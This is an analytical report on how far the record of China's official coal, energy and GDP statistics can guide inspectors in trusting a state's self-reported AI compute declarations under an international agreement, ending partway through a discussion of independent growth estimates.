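# Reliability of Chinese official statistics as a guide to trusting self-reported AI compute data

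## What a compute declaration would contain and how Chinese statistics are compiled

AI compute is the processing capacity of the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Proposals to limit advanced AI by international agreement often start from compute because the largest models need many thousands of specialised chips, which must be bought, housed and supplied with power. Under such an agreement, each state would probably have to make a declaration, meaning its own report of what it has or does. Officials in other countries would then have to decide whether to accept China's figure for its AI compute, for example, query it or act as if it were false.

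China's existing statistics are some help with that decision. The government has published figures for coal, economic output and emissions for decades, and researchers inside and outside China have checked many of them against other evidence, with mixed results. In 2015 the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS), which compiles the national economic and energy figures, substantially raised its past coal data. The record is only a partial guide, because officials compiled the statistics mainly for domestic planning, whereas a compute declaration would go to a rival state and an agreement would depend on it. But much the same kinds of firms, provincial offices and ministries would compile the compute data.

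### Chips, electricity and training runs

A chip inventory is the most direct thing a state could declare. It would list AI chips by model, number and location, and an inspector could use it to estimate the most AI training or use those chips could support in a year. An inspector could also visit a listed site and count the chips. But the inventory would not show what the chips are doing, and chips are small enough to move or store.

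Electricity use is a cruder measure that is harder to hide. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. An inspector could use the declared electricity use of each data centre to estimate roughly how much hardware could be running there and whether it was busy. But the same power could also run ordinary cloud computing, or newer chips that do more work per watt.

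A declaration of training runs would name the developer of each model and give the dates of training, the chips used and the number of arithmetic operations. This declaration comes closest to covering what the parties to an agreement would want to limit. It is also the hardest to check afterwards, because a finished run leaves little evidence except files and logs that the developer controls.

### Correctness and completeness

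Suppose a state declares forty data centres holding 300,000 chips, and inspectors visit all forty and count 300,000. The declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the state has a forty-first data centre, and counting chips in the other forty will not reveal it. Nuclear inspectors learned this distinction in Iraq, where they had been checking declared material while the government ran an undeclared enrichment programme.

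Baker, Kulp and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, makes much the same distinction. Inspectors would have to verify that declared uses of AI compute comply with the rules and, separately, that no undeclared uses exist. The second task involves both accounting for everything that known data centres do and establishing that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. So a state could declare every data centre it owns and still leave out a training run inside one of them.

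The paper considers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would therefore not need to find every university cluster, and a declaration could be slightly incomplete without this mattering. The amount of undeclared compute that would matter depends on the agreement, and Baker and colleagues caution that a rule can be perfectly verifiable and still fail to address the risk that prompted it.

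### Units

Chinese agencies give national compute totals in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second, which equals 1,000 PFLOPS or a million TFLOPS. The official term for the part that serves AI is "intelligent computing power" (智能算力).

A chip's speed depends on how many binary digits (bits) it uses for each number. The FP32 format uses 32 and FP16 uses 16. Developers do most training at 16 bits or fewer, because models still work well with less precise numbers and the chip can do far more calculations per second.

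If a state declares 100 EFLOPS measured in FP16, the total amounts to about 101,000 H100-equivalents (a quantity of compute expressed as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed), since Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 TFLOPS in FP16 and 100,000,000 ÷ 989 is about 101,000. In standard FP32 arithmetic, the same chip reaches only about 67 TFLOPS, so the state would need roughly 1.5 million H100s. Nvidia also advertises an FP16 speed twice as high, which applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a set pattern. Using that speed, about 51,000 chips would be enough to declare 100 EFLOPS. The highest of these chip counts is almost thirty times the lowest, though all three are consistent with an honest declaration.

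Even with the format settled, an H100-equivalent measures only peak speed. It excludes memory and the links between chips, so a cluster of Chinese chips may get less training done than an H100 cluster with the same rating.

Once the units are fixed, an inspector can check one kind of declaration against another. If a state declares 101,000 H100-equivalents and a single 90-day training run that used them all at 40% of their rated speed, the run comes to about 3 × 10^26 operations. Even at full speed, those chips could not complete a declared run of 10^27 operations in the same period. If the electricity figures show that the site was equally busy for the other nine months, the inspector has reason to ask what else was running.

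### How a Chinese figure is made

Most Chinese economic statistics start as reports from firms. Larger firms file online with the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS), which surveys a sample of smaller ones. Local statistics offices follow up with firms in their area and check their returns. Ministries that oversee a single sector run their own surveys. The NBS then combines these sources and adjusts them where they disagree. About every five years, an economic census tries to cover every business in the country, and the NBS revises earlier years to match. These revisions can be large. After the first census, which covered 2004, the NBS raised its estimate of that year's GDP by about 17%, mostly because the census had found service businesses that the regular returns missed.

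The National Data Administration (NDA) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) are the most likely compilers of compute data. Both publish compute totals. The NDA, founded in 2023, also reports on a national compute monitoring platform, while MIIT oversees the telecoms and electronics industries. Electricity figures would probably come from the grid companies through the National Energy Administration and the NBS. No agency is an obvious compiler of data on training runs. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers AI services before they open to the public, but registration falls short of a record of how a developer trained the model.

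The NDA already has a reporting chain for compute, at least on paper. In January 2025 the NBS approved the NDA's rules for an annual survey of data resources (国家数据局, *全国数据资源统计调查制度*, 2025). Most of the questions concern stored data, and compute is a minor part. Firms file online by 28 February for the previous year. Each province's data bureau decides which local firms the survey covers, presses them to file, checks their returns and sends them to the NDA for a final decision. State firms under central control bypass the province, and their headquarters combine the subsidiaries' figures and report directly. Banks report through the financial regulator.

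Respondents report compute in TFLOPS on the forms, which define it as the capacity an organisation has built for heavy computation, counting GPUs and CPUs together. GPUs do most AI work, while CPUs are the general-purpose processors found in every server, so the figure mixes AI compute with other computing capacity. The rules also do not specify a number format, so a firm with one H100 could comply by entering either 989 or 67 TFLOPS, depending on the format it chose.

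On several forms, firms report what share of their servers are "intelligent computing servers", to separate AI compute from the rest. Central state firms calculate this share by counting servers. Technology firms and banks divide the storage space on their AI servers by the storage space on all their servers. Multiplying the TFLOPS figure by either share would not give AI compute, because neither server counts nor disk space measure processing speed. If ten of a firm's hundred servers are AI machines, it reports 10% by the first method, though those ten may provide nearly all of its processing speed.

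The forms miss some compute. Companies outside the information technology sector that have revenue above 100 million yuan and have built their own computing centre, data centre or private cloud fill in a form with no field for compute. A carmaker that trains driving software on its own chips would report its AI spending and the volume of its training data, but not the chips. The rules also list no military units among the respondents, although they require defence firms with secret designations to file under their public names. Other chips could be counted twice when the figures are added up, because national laboratories report the compute they rent alongside what they own. The rules require cloud companies to exclude storage they rent to customers, but have no such requirement for compute.

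The checks on compute figures are weak. For stored data, the form for central state firms includes sensible arithmetic tests, such as requiring the total to be no smaller than the sum of its seven parts. Its only test for compute is that the number of TFLOPS must be at least as large as the percentage of intelligent servers. Those two quantities are unrelated, and practically any entry would pass. The forms for technology firms and banks have no test on compute at all. Officials who compile the totals must also compare each figure with earlier ones and ask the respondent about big changes. That should catch a slipped decimal point, but it would miss a firm that overstated its capacity by a third every year. The quality-control rules provide for neither site visits nor a periodic full recount like the one the NBS gets from the economic census.

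The survey is limited evidence because it is new, it was designed to collect information about data, and nothing in its rules indicates that the EFLOPS totals Beijing publishes come from it. It does show what a Chinese agency asked for when it set out to count compute across the economy, which was much less than a chip inventory. No field records chip models or electricity use. For training, the survey counts models with more than about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a threshold so low that the count reveals almost nothing about the largest runs.

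Chinese law also prohibits giving an inspector the firm-by-firm returns behind a national total. The rules quote the Statistics Law, which requires respondents to file true and complete returns. Article 28 of that law forbids anyone to disclose survey data that could identify a single respondent, or to use it for anything except statistics. Statistical laws in other countries give similar protection. China would have to collect a proper inventory under some other authority, or the inspector would have to rely on the total.

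### Four ways a figure can be wrong

Poor coverage is the most innocent fault. Compilers miss part of what they meant to count, as the NDA's survey would miss the carmaker's chips. The figure is usually too low and is revised upward after a more thorough count.

Changes in definition can distort comparisons between years. If an agency switches from FP32 to FP16, or starts to include smaller data centres, its total jumps even if no chips have been added. Statisticians call this a series break. It does no harm if the agency publishes the change and restates the earlier years, but it can mislead badly if the agency does neither.

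Falsification by those who report means that a firm, city or province gives higher authorities a number it knows is wrong. Whether the number is too high or too low depends on what the sender stands to gain. A city that has promised its superiors a computing hub has a motive to inflate its figure, and a firm holding smuggled chips has a motive to leave them out. Such falsification also deceives the central government, which may want the truth as much as a foreign inspector does.

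An inspector would worry most about concealment by the central government, in which national authorities know the true figure and declare a different one. Poor coverage and local falsification tend to leave contradictions in the data, because the offices involved do not coordinate their errors. A central government concealing something could try to make its chip, electricity and trade figures agree.

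An official looking at a single number often cannot tell these four problems apart. A Chinese total 20% below an outside estimate might reflect any of them, or the estimate might be wrong. Each problem needs a different response. Better forms fix poor coverage, a published method deals with changed definitions, and independent audits help against local falsification. An inspector needs evidence that the central government does not control to counter concealment by that government. A poor record on the first three problems is also weak evidence about the fourth, since a government can run a sloppy statistical system without meaning to deceive anyone abroad, or lie despite having excellent statistics.

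### US-China talks in late 2026

None of the US-China agreements on AI announced so far requires either country to declare its compute. The two governments held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. By the end of the visit, they had agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the Chinese statement as a single page with few details. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Stan also quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift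 toward global governance". A compulsory exchange of chip inventories would be hard to reconcile with that position.

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a state-media account that cited people close to the negotiations, suggests that the Chinese side had a fuller agenda for November. It wanted the two countries to agree on what makes a risk "major", to bring AI into wider exchanges with more countries taking part, and to settle which incidents each must report, how fast, and what happens if one fails to. The incident-reporting proposal is the closest the talks come to a compute declaration, but it covers events, such as a model escaping control, rather than stocks of hardware.

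Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese readout does not mention that commitment. In the version edited by Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, and the two sides agree to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). The dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). It would complicate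 any future declaration, because an honest Chinese inventory would show Washington how well its export controls were working.

It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Gilad Abiri's opinion piece of 24 November for 财新网, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as scheduled for that month, and neither government appears to have published a result since. Abiri suggested that the next topic be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. None of these accounts mentions declarations of chips, electricity or training runs. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

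## Do the totals balance? The 2015 coal revision

China burns more coal than the rest of the world combined, but its official figures left much of it out until 2015, when the NBS raised the figures for every year since 2000, in one case by 17%. The bureau's own tables had contained a warning sign for several years, because they showed far more coal entering the economy than users reported burning. An inspector could make the same kind of comparison with a declaration of AI chips.

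### How the new figures came out

The correction began with the third National Economic Census, which collected data for 2013. In May 2015 the NBS published higher energy totals for every year since 2000 in the *China Statistical Abstract*, a yearly volume of summary tables. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) was one of the few foreign bodies to examine the change before the newspapers did. The new tables gave neither coal tonnages nor a reason for the revision, according to the EIA's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015). The tonnages appeared that August in the *China Energy Statistical Yearbook*.

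Carbon Pulse's *China's coal use up to 17% higher than reported* (2015) noted that Reuters had reported the new data in September. The story spread only in early November, when the *New York Times* put it on the front page, less than a month before the Paris climate summit. AFP's *China raises coal use figures by billions of tonnes* (2015) then reported that China had been underreporting its coal use for years. The first of the new figures had been in print for about six months by then.

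### Why the reported sizes differ

The 17% in the headlines is the largest revision for a single year, measured by weight. The NBS raised its figure for 2012 coal consumption from 3.5 to 4.1 billion tonnes, according to Dialogue Earth's *China's coal conundrum*. The EIA's figure of up to 14% covers 2000 to 2013 and measures energy content.

The size of the revision depends on whether coal is measured by weight or by energy, because coal varies in quality. For 2013 the revision was about 16% by weight but 13.6% by energy. The added coal therefore held roughly 15% less energy per tonne than the coal already in the statistics, unless the NBS changed its conversion factors at the same time.

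The percentage increases are smaller for totals over many years because the NBS revised the early years less. Bloomberg New Energy Finance (BNEF) put the increase for 2000–2012 at 7% by weight and 11% by energy, according to NRDC, a US environmental group. Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew calculated an increase of 9.5% by energy for 2000–2013 in *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions*. These estimates are not fully consistent, and any of the percentages can mislead a reader who does not know the unit and the years.

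The revision also created a break in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) international energy statistics. The IEA at first had detailed new balances for China only for 2011 to 2013, so it warned of breaks between 2010 and 2011 in its *Special data release with revisions for the People's Republic of China*.

### The balance test

All the coal a country produces or imports must be used, exported or stored. Analysts can therefore calculate how much was available to use, called apparent consumption, by adding production and imports, subtracting exports, and adding any fall in stocks or subtracting any rise. The residual is apparent consumption minus the amount that users report, and it should be close to zero.

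Korsbakken and colleagues published the numbers for such a calculation for January to September 2015:

| Item | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Production | 2,720 |
| Plus imports | 156 |
| Minus exports | 4 |
| Plus fall in stocks | 12 |
| Apparent consumption | 2,884 |
| Minus consumption estimated by the China Coal Industry Association | 2,900 |
| Residual | −16 |

The association's estimate is a round number, so a residual of −16 million tonnes is indistinguishable from zero. But the test is weakened by incomplete stock figures, which covered only 217 million of the more than 300 million tonnes in stock. The two sides of the sum were also not fully independent, because the association supplied the stock data and some of the production data as well as the estimate.

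The result for 2012, before the revision, was much worse. Apparent consumption was about 3.79 billion tonnes and reported use about 3.51 billion. The residual was 274 million tonnes, or 7.8% of reported use, and only China, the United States and India burned more coal than that in total.

The residual had also grown fivefold in three years. It was 55 million tonnes in 2009, David Fridley of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told NRDC. Even on the revised figures, the energy China obtained from coal grew by only about 15% over the same period. If the surveys had missed a constant share of users, the residual would have grown at about the same rate as coal use. It grew much faster, so the data were getting worse, and the NBS was publishing the evidence of this as statistical error.

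After the revision, the residual for 2013 was only 6 million tonnes. But the correction for 2012 was 600 million tonnes, more than twice the residual that had been the warning sign. The residual had not revealed the rest because the NBS had undercounted supply as well as use. If an unrecorded mine sells coal to an unrecorded factory, the coal is missing from both sides of the balance and the residual does not change. A large residual is therefore good evidence that coal is missing from the statistics, but a small one is only weak evidence that they are complete.

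A second warning sign was that in 2012 the provinces together reported 24% more coal use than the national total, a gap of about 800 million tonnes. Dialogue Earth's *China's coal consumption and CO2 emissions* (2016) also noted that the amounts of coal provinces reported sending to and receiving from each other regularly differed by a few hundred million tonnes. Officials blamed the higher provincial total on double counting by firms with sites in several provinces, which was probably part of the explanation. But the revision moved the national total towards the provincial one, and the gap for 2013 almost disappeared.

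In a reply to a member of the public, the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2023) explained that it calculates national energy use mainly from supply, while provinces rely mainly on reports of consumption. Comparing the national and provincial totals is useful because the methods differ. But the national balance test is weaker, because if statisticians derive use from supply, the residual will be small even when the surveys of users are poor. The test works best when supply and use come from separate records kept by people who do not see each other's numbers.

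### The users who were missed

According to the IEA, the NBS's revised balances assigned to industry most of the coal that had previously had no recorded user. BNEF found that 80% of the additional industrial demand came from sectors such as petrochemicals and textiles, and it traced most of the uncounted coal to small illegal mines that the government had tried to close. Power stations, which are large and easier to track, had not contributed to the undercount, and the NBS lowered its figures for their coal use by 6.3% over the whole period.

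Song Guojun, an environmental economist at Renmin University, told AFP that the official statistics had left out many coal users at county level and below, and some in cities. According to Fridley, statisticians only estimated energy use below the county level until 2009. The 2013 census was their second attempt to collect the data directly.

These users included many small steel mills and coal mines that had opened without official approval, so their owners were unlikely to report their energy use properly, if at all. Similarly, in the years up to 2000, small mines that should have closed under national policy kept producing coal, much of it unreported. Korsbakken and colleagues left those years out of their error estimates because the figures for them were later revised so much.

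### Carbon dioxide estimates

Korsbakken and colleagues' method, applied to the revised energy data, added 925 million tonnes to China's carbon dioxide emissions for 2013, an increase of 11%. For 2000 to 2013 it added 7.6 billion tonnes, almost all of it from coal. *China burns more coal than previously reported* (Physics Today, 2015) pointed out that the revision did not change scientists' estimates of how much carbon dioxide was in the air. Those estimates do not depend on Chinese statistics, but they cannot show how much of the gas came from China.

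While China's coal figures were being revised upward, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production*, estimated that the country's 2013 emissions were 14% lower than in a leading international inventory. They did not trust the reports from coal users, so they calculated energy use from supply and found that it was 10% higher over 2000–2012 than the national statistics showed. They had thus found much of the shortfall in the official figures before they could use the revised data.

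Liu and colleagues' estimate of emissions was low because the coal was poor. They analysed 602 samples from the 100 largest mining areas, along with carbon measurements from 4,243 state-owned mines. Chinese coal contains a lot of ash, so a tonne holds only about 20.6 gigajoules of energy. Multiplying this by 26.32 kilograms of carbon per gigajoule, and assuming that 92% of the carbon burns, gives about 499 kilograms of carbon per tonne of coal. They compared this with a default value of 713 kilograms from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They described their values as 40% lower, though 499 is 30% below 713.

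The Chinese researchers Teng and Zhu (2015) objected to this comparison in *Which estimation is more accurate?* They wrote that the IPCC has no single default for coal, and that 713 kilograms is its value for coking coal, the highest of five types. Liu and colleagues had compared that value with their average for all Chinese coal. China's national inventory for 2005 used about 533 kilograms, much closer to that average. Teng and Zhu also found that the inventory covered sources that Liu and colleagues had left out, such as lime production and waste burning. Counting only the sources that both covered reduced the difference between the two totals from 12% to about 7.6%.

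The IPCC's table confirms that they were right about coking coal. But they had an interest in the outcome, because Zhu worked at a research institute under the commission that had published the national inventory. Even after their corrections, Liu and colleagues' estimate remained below the official one.

The dispute hardly affects the size of the 2015 correction. Much of the argument was about how to convert a tonne of coal into carbon, just as an argument about EFLOPS might depend on the number format. Korsbakken and colleagues started from energy rather than weight, and Liu's figure for carbon per unit of energy is within 0.1% of the one in the national inventory. When they varied the carbon content and the share burned across an unrealistically wide range, the increase for 2013 stayed between 895 million and 1 billion tonnes.

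### How far to trust an early figure

In February 2015 the NBS announced that coal consumption had fallen 2.9% in 2014. The IEA used this figure to estimate that China's carbon dioxide emissions had fallen by about 1.5%. But the 2.9% was a fall in weight. Later data showed that the energy from coal had risen by 0.06%, and Korsbakken and colleagues estimated that emissions had grown by 0.8%. After two more revisions, the 2014 figures showed a 0.7% fall in coal energy, and the estimated growth in emissions was 0.5%. The first reports of a historic fall in emissions were probably wrong, though emissions growth had certainly slowed.

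Korsbakken and colleagues then checked how much each census had changed previously reported growth rates. For 2001 to 2013, the average revision was an increase of 0.38 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.93 points. The largest was 4.9 points, and 11 of the 32 revisions were downward. Reported levels of coal energy use changed far more. The second census raised them by 5–10% in most years after 2000, and the third raised them by 10–15%.

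An early report of 6% growth would therefore be good evidence that coal use had risen, while a report of 0.5% growth would be little evidence of whether it had risen or fallen. These error ranges are based only on past revisions, because outsiders know too little about the NBS's calculations to work out proper ones.

The trend was more reliable than the total because a survey that misses mostly the same users every year can still measure growth fairly well. The trend is of some use to a climate analyst who wants to know whether emissions are rising, but an agreement that capped a country's AI compute would depend on the total.

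### Later revisions and new definitions

Coal figures have continued to conflict with output data. For 2022 the NBS reported a 3.3% rise in coal use, while coal-fired power generation grew only 0.7%, steel output fell 2% and cement output fell 11%. Myllyvirta (2023), in *Contradictory coal data clouds China's CO2 emissions 'rebound' in 2022*, estimated from these outputs that coal use had not grown. A switch from gas to coal could explain at most one percentage point of the difference. The NBS might also have failed to allow for worsening coal quality, or its 2022 figure might have included coal that local officials had left out earlier, when under pressure to meet energy targets.

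The fifth economic census, which covered 2023, again collected data on energy production and consumption (National Bureau of Statistics of China [NBS], *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 1)*). It found 33.27 million businesses and other legal entities in industry and services, 52.7% more than at the end of 2018 (NBS, *The Fifth National Economic Census Achieved Major Outcomes*). The NBS raised GDP for 2023 by 2.7%, partly because of the census (NBS, *Bulletin on the Revision of Annual GDP Data for 2023*, 2024).

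The published figures so far show no sign of another coal revision on the scale of 2015. In June 2026 the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026) put energy use in 2025 at 6.17 billion tonnes of standard coal, 24.2% above 2020. That implies about 4.97 billion tonnes for 2020, almost the same as the 4.98 billion the bureau first announced for that year. The new census may have found few missing energy users, or the bureau may not have finished using the census results.

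The same article shows how much a definition can change a reported figure. Energy use per unit of GDP fell by 16.1% between 2020 and 2025, beating the target of 13.5%. But this calculation excludes non-fossil energy and fuel used as a raw material. With GDP growing by 5.4% a year, the fall was only about 4.5% if all energy is included. The NBS stated what it had excluded, so readers can work out the difference.

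The new measure of carbon intensity (carbon dioxide emitted per unit of GDP) is harder to reconstruct. Annual reports had implied that carbon intensity fell by 12.4% between 2020 and 2025, far short of the 18% target, but in March 2026 the new five-year plan put the fall at 17.7%. The government had not announced a change of method, although a footnote elsewhere indicated that the measure now covered industrial processes.

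Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, applied the balance test again by trying to reproduce the new figure. Under the old definition, emissions had grown by 1,430 million tonnes. Falling cement output and the carbon stored in products such as plastics reduced this, while waste burning and metal production added a little, leaving growth of about 1,070 million tonnes. The official figures imply only 690 million. Myllyvirta could not account for the remaining 380 million tonnes, and suggested that the government either excludes some emissions or fails to monitor them.

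### Concealment or correction?

The 2015 revision can be read in two ways. The first is that China had hidden its coal use until the evidence became too strong to ignore. The residual had been growing for years, the provinces had reported much higher totals, and the NBS published its new figures without explaining them. Nobody outside the bureau knows exactly how it recalculated the earlier years, and Dialogue Earth left open the possibility that statisticians adjusted the method to make the totals match.

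But a government trying to hide its coal use would have had little reason to publish the residual, or to correct the total months before the Paris summit. The NBS had also raised its coal figures after the two earlier censuses. Dialogue Earth added that the 2015 revision increased non-fossil energy by an even larger percentage than coal, and officials who wanted to look green would have been unlikely to understate non-fossil energy.

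The second reading, that a statistical office was correcting its own mistakes, is much more likely. The errors were concentrated among small firms and unapproved mines, where the surveys were weakest. The correction also made China look worse, and an inspector can take such a correction as better evidence of honesty than one that helps the government. The central government may not correct every figure so readily. The change to carbon intensity in 2026 brought China close to a target it had been on course to miss, and the government did not publish the method.

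### The rule for compute

An inspector should treat an unexplained residual in a compute declaration as a warning, especially if it grows, but not as proof that the central government is hiding something. The coal record suggests looking first for small unregistered holders and for owners with a reason to avoid registration. With chips, these might be firms outside the technology sector or buyers of smuggled hardware.

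Such a gap could still matter. If China declared 1 million H100-equivalents and the true total was 17% higher, 170,000 would be missing from the declaration. They would be hard to use for one large training run if they were spread over thousands of small firms, but if they were in a single data centre, they would be more than enough for the run of 3 × 10^26 operations described earlier, which needed 101,000. An inspector could not tell which was the case from the size of the gap.

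The correction might also come too late, since a developer can complete a large training run in a few months. The coal residual began to grow rapidly after 2009, but the NBS did not publish revised figures until 2015. If the next economic census covers 2028 and takes as long to process as the one for 2013, an error in the figures for 2026 could last until 2030.

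## Who gains from a wrong figure? The GDP disputes

Owners of unapproved coal mines had a reason to hide their output from the statistics. Chinese officials mostly have a reason to overstate gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, because they win promotion for fast growth. Economists have argued for decades about how much of this exaggeration remains in the national figures. The official growth rate for 2025 was 5%, while outside estimates range from 2.5% to more than 5%.

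### Why local officials overstate output

*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Hsieh, Song and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the habit of overstating output spread after the Communist Party changed its rules for evaluating officials in the late 1990s. The new criteria included the speed of economic development and the growth of government revenue. Wei Xiong, an economist whose comment appeared with the paper, described the system as a tournament in which the central government compares officials of the same rank and promotes those whose regions perform best. Officials can improve their region's results by building roads and airports or by overstating its output.

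Local leaders also have the means to change the figures. Local statistics bureaus are formally branches of the NBS, but local governments pay for them and decide which of their staff to promote.

In Xiong's simple model, exaggerating output costs a province money. The province collects tax on its true output, Y, but owes the central government a share of its reported output, Y′. It therefore keeps tY − cY′, where t is the tax rate and c is the central government's share. If c is 10%, a province that produces 1,000 billion yuan and reports 1,100 billion must send Beijing an extra 10 billion. Leaders with the most to gain from promotion are the most willing to pay this. Xiong added that some commentators suspect fast-growing provinces such as Guangdong of underreporting, which reduces their transfers to Beijing and lets them save some growth to report in a bad year.

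### How the NBS adjusts provincial figures

The NBS knows about these incentives, so it makes its own estimate of national GDP rather than simply adding up the provinces' figures. It uses records such as land sales, vehicle registrations and customs data. The difference between the provinces' total and the national figure shows how much it has adjusted. In the mid-1990s the provinces' total was 4–6% below national GDP. After 2003 it exceeded national GDP, and from 2006 the excess settled at about 5% of GDP.

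Almost all of this excess came from industry. On the spending side of the accounts it came from investment, which local officials report project by project and nobody audits. By 2016 the provinces' combined reported investment exceeded the amount the NBS accepted by about 13% of GDP. A province's spending has to equal its output in the accounts, so local statisticians entered whatever figure for trade with other places made the two match. Every province would therefore have passed a balance test like the one for coal. The NBS ignores the provinces' trade figures and uses customs records.

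Provincial GDP figures that add up to more than the national total do not prove that the provinces falsified anything. In *The quality of China's GDP statistics*, Holz (2014) found, using the figures as first published, that the provinces' total had exceeded the national one since 1997, and by 2004 the excess was 19%. The provinces' figure for services was 37% above the national one, which looked like gross exaggeration until the economic census raised the national figure by 49%. As with coal, the provinces had recorded activity that the national total missed.

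Outsiders can no longer make this comparison. In 2019 the NBS took over the calculation of provincial GDP, and the provincial and national totals now nearly agree. The reform probably improved the provincial figures, but it also removed a useful warning sign, since the same office now produces both sets of figures.

### Were the adjustments large enough?

Hsieh and colleagues tested whether a 5% adjustment was enough by comparing industrial output with receipts from value-added tax, which firms pay on the difference between their sales and purchases. Local governments had to pass 75% of this tax to the central government for most of the period, so faking receipts would have cost them money. Buyers and sellers also had conflicting interests, because a buyer can deduct the tax shown on a seller's invoice. Since 2005, a national computer network has let tax officials match the two sides' records.

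If tax rules and evasion stay the same, tax receipts should grow about as fast as industrial output. Up to 2007 they grew faster, as enforcement improved, and reached 12.9% of reported industrial output. By 2016 that share had fallen to 9.3%. Between 2009 and 2016 receipts grew by about 5.3% a year, 3.4 percentage points slower than reported output.

Industry makes up about a third of China's economy, so correcting its growth by 3.4 points lowers GDP growth by about 1.1 points. Hsieh and colleagues then corrected wholesale and retail trade in the same way. They also reduced construction output, because their lower GDP figures implied less investment and therefore less building. Their results are for nominal growth, which includes inflation:

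| Average nominal GDP growth, 2010–16 | % a year |
|---|---|
| Official figure | 11.50 |
| After correcting industry | 10.37 |
| After also correcting wholesale and retail trade | 9.96 |
| After also correcting construction | 9.65 |
| Alternative estimate from electricity, rail freight and trade | 10.88 |

The paper's main result, which uses the full correction, is that official growth was about 1.8 percentage points a year too high. When Hsieh and colleagues adjusted for inflation using the official price indices, China's reported GDP for 2016 was about 13% above their estimate. The NBS's adjustments for local exaggeration were roughly right until 2007–08. Local exaggeration then increased, but the NBS kept its adjustment at about 5%.

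For the last row of the table, Hsieh and colleagues measured how industrial output in each province had moved with indicators that are harder to fake, then used that relationship to predict output after 2008. David Dollar, an economist who also commented on the paper, pointed out that this method reduces growth by only 0.62 points. Nearly all the difference between the two methods comes from 2010 and 2011, when growth was overstated by 3.3 points a year according to the tax method but understated by 0.4 according to the indicators. Dollar suspected that tax exemptions for exporters, which the government had restored during the financial crisis, slowed tax receipts without slowing production. For 2012–16, the two methods give overstatements of 1.3 and 1.0 points.

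The safer conclusion is therefore that growth was overstated by about one point a year. The indicator method's estimate could be too low, because it assumes the figures from before 2008 were accurate and measures only how much less accurate later figures became. Hsieh himself said in the discussion that he did not think the official statistics were very far from the truth, and that he had found similar discrepancies in Singapore's accounts.

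Dollar also noted that, by both methods, much of the problem lies in ten provinces in the north-east and the interior. Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Shandong, which produce a large share of China's GDP, had fairly reliable figures. A foreign official judging provincial figures should therefore not apply the same discount to every province.

### The evidence against central fabrication

Holz accepted that local officials falsify data but was not convinced by the evidence that the NBS falsifies the national total. A well-known challenge put growth in 1998 at 5.7% instead of the official 7.8%. When Holz repeated the calculation with revised prices, he got 7.2%. Other critics compared GDP with energy use and freight, but in 1998 the government changed which firms reported those figures. The freight data also missed a growing number of private hauliers.

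Holz then tested the digits of the published figures. In many genuine data sets, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. This pattern is called Benford's law, and invented numbers often don't fit it. The GDP data mostly did. Holz acknowledged that this could mean either that the NBS falsifies little or that its staff know about Benford's law.

The NBS could change the growth rate without being caught. Real growth depends on how much of the rise in nominal GDP statisticians attribute to prices, and the NBS does not publish the overall price index it uses. After the 2004 census, it raised average growth for 1992–2004 from the 9.2% first published to 9.9%. Holz calculated that the figure would have been 10.9% if the NBS had kept its original price estimates. An office that wanted the highest possible growth rate would have kept them, but the example also shows how much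 the NBS could change the figure by revising its price estimates.

In 2007, the larger industrial firms apparently produced 109% of all industrial output, which is impossible because the total includes their own output. The NBS stopped publishing their output after that and restricted researchers' access to the firm-level data. In August 2023, it suspended its youth unemployment rate after the rate had reached a record 21.3%. It resumed publication five months later with students excluded and a rate of 14.9%. There are good reasons to exclude students, but the timing made the change look suspicious. A compute agreement would need to specify in advance which tables each state must publish, and treat a missing table as a failure to declare.

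### What lights, trade and household spending show

Researchers have also tried to measure China's growth without using its GDP data, and they disagree even about whether the official figures are too high or too low. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, compared growth with satellite readings of China's night lights and found no support for the view that official growth was exaggerated. A related paper by Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin is titled *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated*. But Hu and Yao, who also used night lights, found an overstatement roughly twice as large as Hsieh and colleagues did, according to a participant in the discussion of the Hsieh paper.

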